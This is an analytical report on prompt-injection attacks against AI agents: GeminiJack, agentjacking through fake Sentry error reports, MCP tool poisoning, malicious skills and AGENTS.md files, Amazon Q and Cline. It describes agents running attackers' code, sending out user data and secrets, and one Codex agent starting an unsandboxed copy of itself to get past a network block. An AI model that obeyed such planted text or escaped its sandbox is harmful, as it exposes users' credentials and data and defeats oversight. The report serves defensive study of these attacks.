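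This is still a goal hijack because the attacker's instructions added an objective, even though they left the original one in place. Adding an objective suits an attacker better than replacing the task, since an assistant that suddenly stopped answering questions would attract attention.

GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that the security company Noma published in December 2025, worked the same way. Gemini Enterprise can search a company's Gmail, Calendar and Docs, and an attacker could plant instructions in any of them by sending an email, sending a calendar invitation or sharing a document. As SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* recounts, an employee who asked to see the company's budgets would get them, but if the planted document also dealt with budgets, Gemini would retrieve it too and follow the attacker's instructions.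 Nobody had to open the document, and the attacker could share it without triggering a notification. As in EchoLeak, the data was sent out in the address of an image.

In Ravia's account of EchoLeak, the attacker's instructions made the assistant select from data already in its context window, so what the attacker could steal depended partly on what the employee had asked. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the planted instructions in GeminiJack went further and made Gemini run a new search of the attacker's choosing, for example for emails from the sales department. GeminiJack therefore involved both goal hijack and tool misuse, the second stage, which is barely visible in EchoLeak.

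Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, according to SC Media (SecurityWeek gives May), and Google had resolved it by November. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate but has not explained the fix. Noma wrote in its blog post that the fix addresses the underlying confusion between instructions and content, but this is hard to assess because its research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Noma does not know what Google changed. The OECD's incident monitor classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident in *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), because no one has reported any harm from it.

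### Office assistants since EchoLeak

Google has since described a broader set of defences for Gemini in its office products. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists fixed rules that require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another. Google can change these rules quickly when someone finds a new attack. It also generates variants of known attacks and uses them to train Gemini to ignore instructions hidden in data. Gavish reports that this has lowered the success rate of attacks but gives no figures. According to Google's help page, Gemini may warn users about a suspicious email, leave it out of a summary or decline to answer.

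Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares two new options for Microsoft's customers. One is a filter that blocks emails containing prompt injections before they reach the mailbox. The other is a rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the company, including messages that have already arrived. The filter has to recognise an attack, and EchoLeak's email was written to avoid detection. The rule doesn't depend on detection, and Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal matters. But much office work involves outsiders, and under this rule the meeting assistant could not have read the supplier's message about which days were convenient.

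These measures have not ended the attacks. In August 2026 Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with poisoning of Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) explains that each began with an email the victim did not have to open, and that an ordinary request to Copilot triggered it. The attacks sent the data out in different ways, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox,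 an isolated environment, that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

Microsoft patched the three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no use against real victims. Its researchers still concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells security products and has an interest in saying so, but the same team did get data out of the same assistant by the same general method more than a year after EchoLeak, and an image was again one of the ways out for the data.

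Office assistants can do much more than they could in early 2025. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork drafts and sends email, posts in Teams, declines meetings and reorganises folders, according to a guide by PromptArmor, another security company. An attacker who hijacked it might not need to extract data through an image, and could attempt sabotage or fraud as well as theft. The damage would depend largely on which of those actions Cowork could take without human approval.

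## Agentjacking: planted error reports and the misuse of permitted tools

Coding agents can do far more than Copilot could when Aim Security attacked it. Many run on a developer's computer, where they read files, change code, install software and execute commands. In June 2026 the start-up Tenet Security showed that a stranger could make such an agent run hostile code by sending a fake error report to a service the agent consulted. Tenet named the attack agentjacking. It illustrates tool misuse, the second stage of the kill chain, much more fully than EchoLeak does.

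Tenet Security, which discovered the attack, describes it in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). Tenet sells security for AI agents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch about a week after the post appeared, so the post's broader claims need some caution.

### From a public key to a developer's computer

Sentry is a popular service that collects error reports. When an online shop's checkout page crashes in a customer's browser, code on the page sends Sentry the error message and some technical details, which the shop's developers use to find the bug. The code contains a key, called a DSN, that identifies the shop's project. Anyone can read the key in the page's source. Sentry considers this safe because the key lets its holder send reports but not read them.

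This was a reasonable view while only people read the reports. A stranger could always send a false one, but it would mostly waste a developer's time. Now many developers connect Sentry to a coding agent through an MCP server and ask the agent to fix any outstanding errors.

The attacker copies the key from the target's website and uses it to submit an invented error report that includes supposed instructions for resolving the error. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker formats these instructions in Markdown so that they look identical to Sentry's own template when the MCP server passes them to the agent. In Tenet's demonstration, the instructions recommended running a diagnostic package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. When the developer asked the agent to deal with the unresolved errors, it retrieved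 the report, mistook the recommendation for Sentry's advice, and downloaded and ran the package.

The package ran with all the developer's rights on that computer. Tenet used its own harmless package, but a hostile one could have sent the attacker the developer's keys to cloud services and code repositories. According to the technology vendor Propelex, Tenet's package confirmed that it could reach such credentials and sent back only limited information, labelled as security research.

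The attack counts as a goal hijack under the rule in *The Agent Incident Registry* because the planted text redirected the agent's decisions, even though the agent was still trying to fix the bug as the developer had asked. Tool misuse followed when the agent ran the attacker's package from the command line. The attack also reached the third stage, since the package could contain hostile code, although the agent trusted it only because the error report recommended it.

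### How many agents and organisations

Tenet tested the attack on three of the most widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that it worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, where agents run unattended. Infosecurity Magazine gives a success rate of 85% across the agents. There is no published breakdown by agent, so it is unclear whether one resists the attack better than the others.

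Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that let an outsider submit false reports. They ranged from solo developers to very large companies, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* mentions a cloud-security vendor among them. This is a count of possible entry points, because Sentry's keys are public by design and an organisation is at risk from this attack only if its developers also let a coding agent read the reports.

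The strongest result is that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. That is about 4% of the 2,388 organisations on Tenet's list, but it isn't a success rate, because Tenet may not have sent all of them a test report. Propelex writes that the 100 had consented to the test. Infosecurity Magazine calls them "real-world targets", and neither it nor Hackread mentions consent. Consent affects the strength of the evidence as well as the ethics of the test, because an organisation that had agreed to take part might have set up its agents specially.

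Tenet says the attack needs nothing from the developer beyond the usual request to look into errors. How often that is true depends on the agent's settings. According to the *Security Advisory* from Embrace The Red, a blog about attacks on AI systems, most AI systems ask the user by default before they use a tool, but many users probably switch to unsupervised use over time. The blog calls this the "normalization of deviance".

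The agents ran the package even when Tenet had instructed them to ignore untrusted data. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues found may explain this, since Tenet wrote the planted text in the style of Sentry's guidance.

Whether criminals have used agentjacking is unclear, according to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*.

### Who should fix it

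Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June and published its findings six days later. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration, which an attacker could avoid by using different wording.

Sentry's position is stronger than that filter suggests. It has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, and a genuine error message can contain almost any text. It could label the reports as untrusted before passing them to an agent, but Tenet's own tests suggest agents would often ignore the label. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry pointed instead to middleware, software that sits between the service and the agent.

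Even a complete fix at Sentry would leave other routes open. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that Cloudflare and Datadog use similar public keys. The Next Web also lists support tickets, documentation and GitHub issues as routes, and the coding tool Cline was breached through a GitHub issue title.

The press reports mention no reply from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor. Anthropic and OpenAI did respond to a similar discovery that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could lead the three companies' coding agents to run an attacker's code or give up credentials, and that all three released mitigations. Anthropic issued several patches. These fixes did not remove the general weakness, and organisations with similar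 default settings may still be at risk.

Tenet released Agent-JackStop, a free tool meant to make Cursor and Claude Code more resistant to instructions in untrusted data.

### What the logs would show

Suppose the online shop's security team investigates the day after an attack. Sentry's records show an error report submitted with a valid key. The MCP server's records show a query from the developer's account. The coding agent started the package manager on the developer's computer, as it does many times a day, and the network log shows a download from a registry the whole company uses. If the attacker then used a stolen token to copy private code, the code-hosting service would record a valid token belonging to an employee with access.

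None of these systems has evidence of a break-in, because each checks only whether an account is allowed to do something. The developer is allowed to read error reports and install packages, and the agent acts as the developer. The security blogger zerberos points out that the agent also works from the developer's machine during the developer's working hours, so the place and time look normal. Tenet calls this the "Authorized Intent Chain", and Hackread quotes Tenet's explanation that security tools look for unauthorised behaviour and "this attack contains none".

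The name is misleading because the developer authorised the agent to run commands but never intended this one. Tenet also goes too far in calling the attack invisible to every security control. The shop's logs would contain the name of a package that nobody there had used before. No single entry would look wrong, but if the team also had a record of what the agent read just before it ran the package, they could trace the command back to the error report.

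Tenet followed up in August with an attack it calls Ghostjacking, in which a hijacked agent uses its existing access to reroute a company's email and web traffic around the firewall. The attacker can also leave instructions in the agent's configuration or memory so that the attack persists. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports Tenet's estimate that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable.

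### Harmful arguments and harmful sequences

In agentjacking, the agent used a permitted tool, and the harm came from the argument, meaning the value the agent passed to the tool. A developer who lets an agent install packages is thinking of those the project needs, but the permission covers every package in the registry.

Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't always stop it from leaking data. Embrace The Red examined an MCP server from Anthropic that lets an agent post messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. An administrator can restrict the server to one private channel that outsiders can't read, but letting the agent post there without supervision is still risky because chat services often fetch a preview of any link in a message. If the agent put private data into a link, the data could get out as it did in EchoLeak.

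Tool misuse can also consist of a sequence of calls that are each harmless on their own. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* examines how a support ticket could expose a company's table of secrets. Suppose a support agent can read tickets, look up records in a database and write replies. An attacker opens a ticket whose text leads the agent to look up a confidential record and include it in the reply. The agent needs all three abilities for support work and uses each in the ordinary way. The harm comes from combining them, which sends confidential data to the attacker.

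Trend Micro compares this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already in the victim's program instead of bringing their own. The agent's tools correspond to the fragments, and the attacker's text determines the order in which the agent uses them. Security researchers Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, call a similar pattern cross-tool orchestration.

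A careful reviewer checking an agent's actions might notice an unfamiliar package name in a single command. The database lookup in the support example is harder to catch because it could be normal for another customer's ticket. The reviewer would have to know where the request came from and where the record was going.

### Tools that change their description

An agent can also misuse a tool because someone has tampered with the tool's description. An MCP server describes each of its tools in ordinary language, and the model reads these descriptions, so whoever writes one can include instructions to the model.

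Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) called this attack "tool poisoning" and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and the automation service Zapier among those susceptible. Willison discusses an example in which a tool appears only to add two numbers. The tool also has a field for a side note, and its description contains instructions for the model to read a private file, put the contents in that field and avoid alarming the user. The tool then returns the correct sum while passing the file's contents to the MCP server's owner.

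Invariant Labs followed this on 7 April with an attack on WhatsApp users. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two MCP servers. One is a legitimate server that lets the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belongs to the attacker and offers a random fact of the day.

In the attack described in SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the attacker's server first gave its tool an innocent description, which the user accepted. The server later replaced it with one that told the agent to use the WhatsApp tool to send the user's conversations to a phone number the attacker controlled. The agent then sent them through the legitimate server in what appeared to be an ordinary message. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because it protects messages in transit between users, and the agent could read them as the user does.

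Invariant also showed a simpler attack that needed no hostile server. The blogger pratikdhanave (2025) explains in *WhatsApp MCP exploited* that the attacker could put the instructions in a WhatsApp message to the victim. As with the meeting assistant's mailbox, the weakness is that anyone can write to the agent.

In the two-server version, the third stage of the kill chain comes first, because the hostile server the user installed causes the goal hijack and the tool misuse.

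### Why approving a tool once gave little protection

The user approved a tool that supplied random facts, a sensible decision at the time. But the server could later change the tool's description, and the approval still applied to the new version, which the user had never seen. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

A more careful initial check might not have helped even if the description had been hostile from the beginning. Many programs show the full description to the model but not to the user (pratikdhanave, 2025, *MCP Tool Poisoning Attacks*).

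The agent also never had to call the random-fact tool. Its description was already in the context window, where it could influence how the agent used WhatsApp, a tool the user had approved separately and had good reason to trust. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes this as a general flaw. Asking for approval when the agent calls a tool is too late, because the description has already reached the model. Keeping the two servers apart does not solve the problem either, since the model reads text from both and can carry data from one to the other.

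The attacker can also make the change hard to notice in testing. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a poisoned tool description that, like the delayed injections in Brodt and colleagues' account, takes effect only later, when the user types an ordinary phrase. The model then forwards the whole conversation. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only with valuable data, such as an access key or the name of an internal project, so a short test of the tool might never set it off.

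SmarterArticles concludes that the WhatsApp attack made approval prompts irrelevant. This is true of the single approval at installation, but less true of a prompt that shows the recipient and full text before each message is sent. A user who read such a prompt could notice an unfamiliar phone number, but the drift towards unsupervised use suggests that many people would not read every one.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

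In agentjacking, Sentry, a legitimate service, passed on text written by a stranger. In the WhatsApp attack, the hostile text came from a server that the user had little reason to trust. In December 2026, instructions aimed at customers' agents came from a major cloud provider.

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had an agent query his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, during the night before 1 December, requests about his servers, databases and bills began to fail. Some of the responses contained about seven kilobytes of English text addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked for:

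- the developer's login name and the email address he used for his code
- the computer's public internet address and any cloud region it ran in
- the agent's name and model, and the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools

The queries required none of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the text threatened to refuse an agent's further requests and promised it access if it complied. The text told the agent to send the details to an address on Alibaba's own domain, so blocking traffic to unknown servers would not have stopped the transfer.

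ZengLeiPro repeated the requests with a separate program to check whether someone had tampered with his tool or connection. The program received the same text over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. This points to Alibaba's own systems, though the evidence came from one person's machine and another forum user could not reproduce it. The company then confirmed that it had sent the prompts.

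Alibaba Cloud said in a statement on 2 December that a user's agent had made requests at a high rate and triggered an anti-abuse policy. The policy blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and said it would use the details only for security.

Part of this explanation is hard to reconcile with the developer's tests. A single request could bring back the prompt if it carried the exact text the official tool uses to identify itself, while small changes to that text produced ordinary errors. His account may have been flagged after the earlier hour of heavy use, but nobody has established this. The company also had a less intrusive way to recognise some agents. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* documents an optional setting that makes the tool label requests as coming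 from an AI agent. An abuser would presumably leave it off, which may be why the company wanted another method, but there is no evidence that the setting played any part in this case.

ZengLeiPro did not supply the information, and The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had. On that evidence, Alibaba attempted a prompt injection but did not achieve a goal hijack. Alibaba's motive differed from a thief's, but an agent that complied would have disclosed its owner's information without asking the owner. A valid certificate proves only who sent the text, so it would not have helped the agent judge the request.

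Alibaba Cloud has promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to use such measures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use. It has not said whether it received data from any agent before then.

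## Instructions shipped as software: Amazon Q, agent skills and AGENTS.md files

In agentjacking, the planted text reached the agent only when a developer asked about errors. An attacker who gets text into something the victim installs doesn't have to wait for such a question, because the agent loads the text as part of its instructions. This is the third stage of the kill chain, supply-chain code execution.

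Skills are the most obvious example of instructions shipped as software. As *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) explains, a skill can include scripts as well as instructions, and an agent finds and loads it when needed. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all support skills. Agents also read instruction files that developers keep in project folders, such as AGENTS.md, a format shared by Codex, Cursor and several other agents.

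### Hostile code, hostile instructions and later changes

If the office manager installs a skill that helps her AI assistant find cheap train tickets, a script inside the skill could copy the passwords saved on her computer, which would be an ordinary supply-chain attack.

The skill could instead contain only written instructions, including one to forward any email about bank details to an outside address. The assistant would do this with the mailbox access it already has, and a virus scanner that looks for harmful programs would find none. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a real skill file with instructions for agents to send access keys and configuration files to an outside server. The instructions described this as maintenance and included advice not to mention it to the user. The file had been active for nearly two months without being detected on VirusTotal,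 Google's service for checking suspicious files. The drawback for the attacker is that the model may refuse to follow written instructions.

The skill could also be harmless when the manager installs it and become malicious later, after its publisher releases an update or rewrites a web page that the skill refers to. The random-fact tool in the WhatsApp attack changed in this way.

An agent skill starts with access to everything the agent can reach. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that installing a skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity, because nothing separates the skill's instructions from the agent's authority. This overstates the risk for an agent that asks before taking sensitive actions.

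Google researchers Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra suggest that defenders look at four groups of files: those that run commands, those that instruct the agent, those that connect it to tools and servers, and extensions. Settings files are easy to overlook, and the researchers found two that sent Claude Code's traffic through little-known third-party services. The operator of such a service could read a developer's prompts and source code, and could plausibly send hostile instructions back.

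### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's AI coding assistant, which developers can install as an extension to the Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025 an outsider got destructive instructions into version 1.84.0, an official release of the extension.

According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), the attacker submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, to the extension's public code repository. In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud division, blames a GitHub token in the configuration of an automated build system that gave more access than it should have. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the release process then included that code automatically.

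The code ran whenever a developer started the extension. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, it was meant to call the command-line version of Amazon Q. The attacker wanted to delete the developer's files and cloud resources, and needed only a little ordinary code because the agent was already on the developer's computer and could find and delete them with the developer's access. A conventional destructive program would have needed its own code to do this.

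The attack failed because the attacker's syntax error stopped the inserted code from calling the agent. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed nothing in any customer's environment. This is credible, since anyone with a copy of the release can check for the error. But the agent never received the instructions, so nobody knows whether it would have obeyed them. AWS did not state in its bulletin how many people installed version 1.84.0.

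Amazon revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and advised customers to remove every existing copy, including modified versions, because they still contained the malicious code. In its first public statement, dated 23 July and preserved in thenote.app's copy of the *Security Update* (2025), Amazon described only an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification" and said that it had not affected end users. In the bulletin as revised two days later, Amazon acknowledged that it had distributed malicious code with the extension.

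Amazon Q had a related weakness in 2026 that an attacker could exploit without access to Amazon's own repository. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically once a developer opened the project and confirmed that the folder was trustworthy. An attacker could therefore have put such commands in a sample project and sent it to a developer.

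### Skill marketplaces

The attacker in the Amazon case had to get into a large company's release process. Getting a skill into a public marketplace is much easier. *Agent Skills in the Wild* names two marketplaces that collect skills from public code repositories without a mandatory security review.

ClawHub, the skills marketplace for OpenClaw agents, attracted criminals within weeks. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there with help from an OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender analysis that put the share at about 17% in the first few weeks. Snyk, another security vendor, scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed by human review that 76, about 2%, had malicious instructions to the agent in their text.

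These figures are hard to compare. Snyk's 76 are skills with hostile instructions, whereas Koi and Bitdefender counted malicious skills more generally. Snyk also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills, but a careless author can create one without intending harm. A buyer can't tell from any of these percentages how likely a given skill is to be hostile, especially if they choose skills by popularity.

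Several companies now offer scanners that check skills before installation. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that its researchers got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by the skill directory skills.sh. Three of the four skills they wrote took less than an hour to conceive and build. The researchers could read the scanners' source code, as real attackers can.

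Sometimes an agent finds the malicious skill itself. Island, a security company, investigated a campaign that used about 800 fake skills and MCP servers to spread a program that steals passwords and active logins. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found the campaign's code repositories without a link from the researchers. An agent could then pass the attacker's installation instructions on to the user. If the user followed them because the agent had found them, that would be human-agent trust exploitation, even if the agent's goal hadn't changed.

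### The skill that reached 26,000 agents

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported that about 26,000 agents had adopted a skill it created as a test, and that AIR later changed the instructions they followed. *Partnering with Air*, a post by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, calls the research *Story of Skills*. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the test worked.

The skill, called brand-landingpage, offered a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR designed it for people without technical training. To make it look reputable, AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection that already had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which users award to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, so it appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

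The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. The skill itself contained no setup steps. At first the address led to the genuine documentation. Once the skill was widely installed, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

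AIR used those messages to count the agents, some of which were on corporate accounts. The 26,000 should therefore be agents that ran the script, although *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* (Antipov, 2026) calls them installations. Neither account gives the number of agents that read the new page and declined, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The accounts also don't break down the results by model or explain whether AIR counted a person who used the skill twice as one agent or two.

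Both articles include the caveat that the figure is AIR's own and that the company was promoting a managed marketplace for skills. AIR also claimed it could have taken full control of every agent, which is probably an overstatement. An agent that runs an unfamiliar script to install a design tool would probably run a more harmful one too, but some agents work inside a sandbox, and others might inspect a script first and refuse to run one that was obviously written to steal files.

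The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, all rated the skill safe. The Hacker News explains that they examined only the submitted files, and the page that mattered was hosted elsewhere. One scanner's audit from 23 April survives. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) noted that the skill sent agents to outside documentation, but wrongly described AIR's address as "the vendor's domain". Checking who owned the address could have raised suspicion even while the page was still harmless. Gen Agent Trust Hub audited another copy on 2 May and again rated it safe.

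*Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from skills, gives a medium rating to its risk category for outside links that could control an agent while it runs. That seems low for a link that supplies installation instructions. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

Agents may be especially likely to follow instructions on a page that looks like a vendor's documentation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) covers research that traced installations of untrusted code to several coding agents, including Claude and Codex. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents treat vendors' documentation "as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

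Criminals also alter components after people already trust them. The npm package codexui-android gave developers a working remote interface for Codex and had more than 29,000 downloads a week. Çelebi (2026) reports in *Popular Codex package caught exfiltrating authentication credentials* that the malicious code appeared only after the project had become popular. It stole login tokens, and according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads*, some of these never expired. The change was to the package's code, so a scan of the new version could have found it. AIR changed only a web page, so the skill's files stayed exactly as the scanners had approved them.

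### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

An attacker may not need the victim to install anything. In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet explain in the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* that the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the request to install the package near the end.

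This was a real attempted attack on a customer, but Forever Security found it on only one computer and blocked it before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the file started the installation with a macOS program, while the malware campaign behind the package targeted Windows. It is therefore unclear how much harm the package would have done on a Mac.

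Weizman and Samet suggest that a website could have put the file there. A web page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents, and the researchers built one that delivered such a file. Operating systems warn users before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval first. For the attack to work, the user still has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, for instance to tidy it up or work on a new file.

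The researchers then ran the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex carried out the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the team ran the real package once (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

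Codex's sandbox blocked network access, so Codex started another copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. David writes that the planted file contained instructions to do this, but Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, quotes Forever Security as saying that the model wrote the setting itself. Either way, the sandbox offered little protection if the agent could start a process outside it.

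The researchers also wrote their own version of CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's equivalent file. It contained an instruction to change a setting so that Claude's requests went to the researchers' server, which was described as a company gateway. Claude normally asks for approval before making such a change and often refuses, but it complied in about half of the attempts. The requests included the user's login token, which the researchers could use to act as that user. They got their own code to run within the same session in only about a fifth of attempts, according to Cornelißen. No criminal is known to have used this version of the attack.

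Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so this could mean only one employee at each. Its executive summary also gives a different version of the finding, saying that half of the companies have employees who use these assistants at all. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many developers are exposed.

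The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as designed. This understates their responsibility. An agent could ask before following an instruction file that a browser has downloaded, much as an operating system asks before running a downloaded program. Vendors can also block particular attacks. Backslash Security demonstrated a different attack on Codex through AGENTS.md. The text it used no longer works, although the firm considers the underlying problem unsolved.

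Forever Security says it discovered a kind of attack the industry had not documented. Its evidence supports this mainly for the Downloads folder, since Google had already warned in May about hostile instruction files in projects. In late October, the software company JFrog also reported 42 code repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files (Alfred and Bob, 2026, *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files*).

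On 5 December, Unit 42 reported 531 websites that offered coding agents the same file, written as a skill for backing up projects. As Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* explains, an agent that followed it would copy a project's entire saved history to an unknown server. Almost all the sites with a recorded address were on neighbouring parts of one hosting company's network, so a single operator may be behind them. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed the instructions.

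### Why instruction files give an attacker persistence

An instruction in an email affects an agent only while the email is in its context window, unless the agent saves something from it. An agent reads AGENTS.md again each time it starts in the file's folder, so if it refuses a malicious instruction in the file, the attacker gets another try in the next session. If an agent complied half the time and each session were independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in three sessions would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

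Cornelißen points out that since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md files, including those in folders above the user's working folder, as long as those folders have no CLAUDE.md. An AGENTS.md file in Downloads could therefore influence work on a project the user unpacked into a subfolder.

Deleting the file may not be enough. In the Codex attack, the agent added a supposed tool server to its settings, with a start command that installed the malicious package. Those settings apply to every project on the computer, so every later Codex session would run the command. The change to Claude Code's settings applied to only one project, but the attacker would still have the stolen token, and the researchers' server could also send commands back to Claude in the next session. Cleaning up after either attack would mean removing the original file, checking the agent's settings and replacing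 its login credentials.

Developers usually store AGENTS.md with the code, so a hostile line that gets into a shared repository can reach the agents of everyone who downloads the project. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the maintainers to accept the change. *GitInject* (2026) examines agents that review pull requests automatically. An outsider can include an instruction file in a pull request, and the reviewing agent may load it as trusted project guidance. The agent could then leak secrets or overlook bugs in the code under review. As of September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Claude Code's tool for such automation, though not all of them were necessarily vulnerable.

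Some maintainers put this obedience to good use. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, describes how NetworkManager, a Linux project, added a line to its AGENTS.md telling agents to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in any message to the project. Automated checks look for the word, which almost no human contributor would use. systemd, another Linux project, has agents add a note to its README file that a person must remove by hand to confirm they have reviewed the change.

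## The Cline compromise: from an issue title to a published package

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding agent. For about eight hours, developers who installed Cline's command-line program also received OpenClaw, another agent, without asking for it. The publisher used one of Cline's access tokens, most likely obtained through an agent that Cline's maintainers had set up to answer bug reports. If so, the attack began with the title of a single bug report.

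The public record includes a disclosure by the researcher who found the flaw, Cline's account and several outside investigations, but nobody has publicly confirmed how the publisher got the token.

### An agent that anyone could start

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). Sorting issues takes a lot of maintainers' time, so on 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an agent to give the first response. It ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, for routine tasks such as testing and publishing software. When somebody opened an issue, the triage workflow started Anthropic's model Claude, which read the issue, looked through the code and replied.

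The security researcher Adnan Khan describes the setup in *Clinejection*. Anthropic's component for running Claude on GitHub can limit who starts it, but Cline's maintainers let any GitHub user start it. They also let the agent run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read code and post comments, but it has little need to run arbitrary commands.

The maintainers let the agent read the GitHub repository and write on issues, but not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was its Claude API key. Cline's *Post-mortem* later acknowledged that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", a risk that someone looking only at the agent's permissions might have missed.

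This kind of mistake was already public knowledge. As Khan points out, Aikido Security had described the same pattern in its research on agents in GitHub workflows. Aikido published that research on 4 December 2025, just over two weeks before Cline added its agent.

### From the issue title to the package registry

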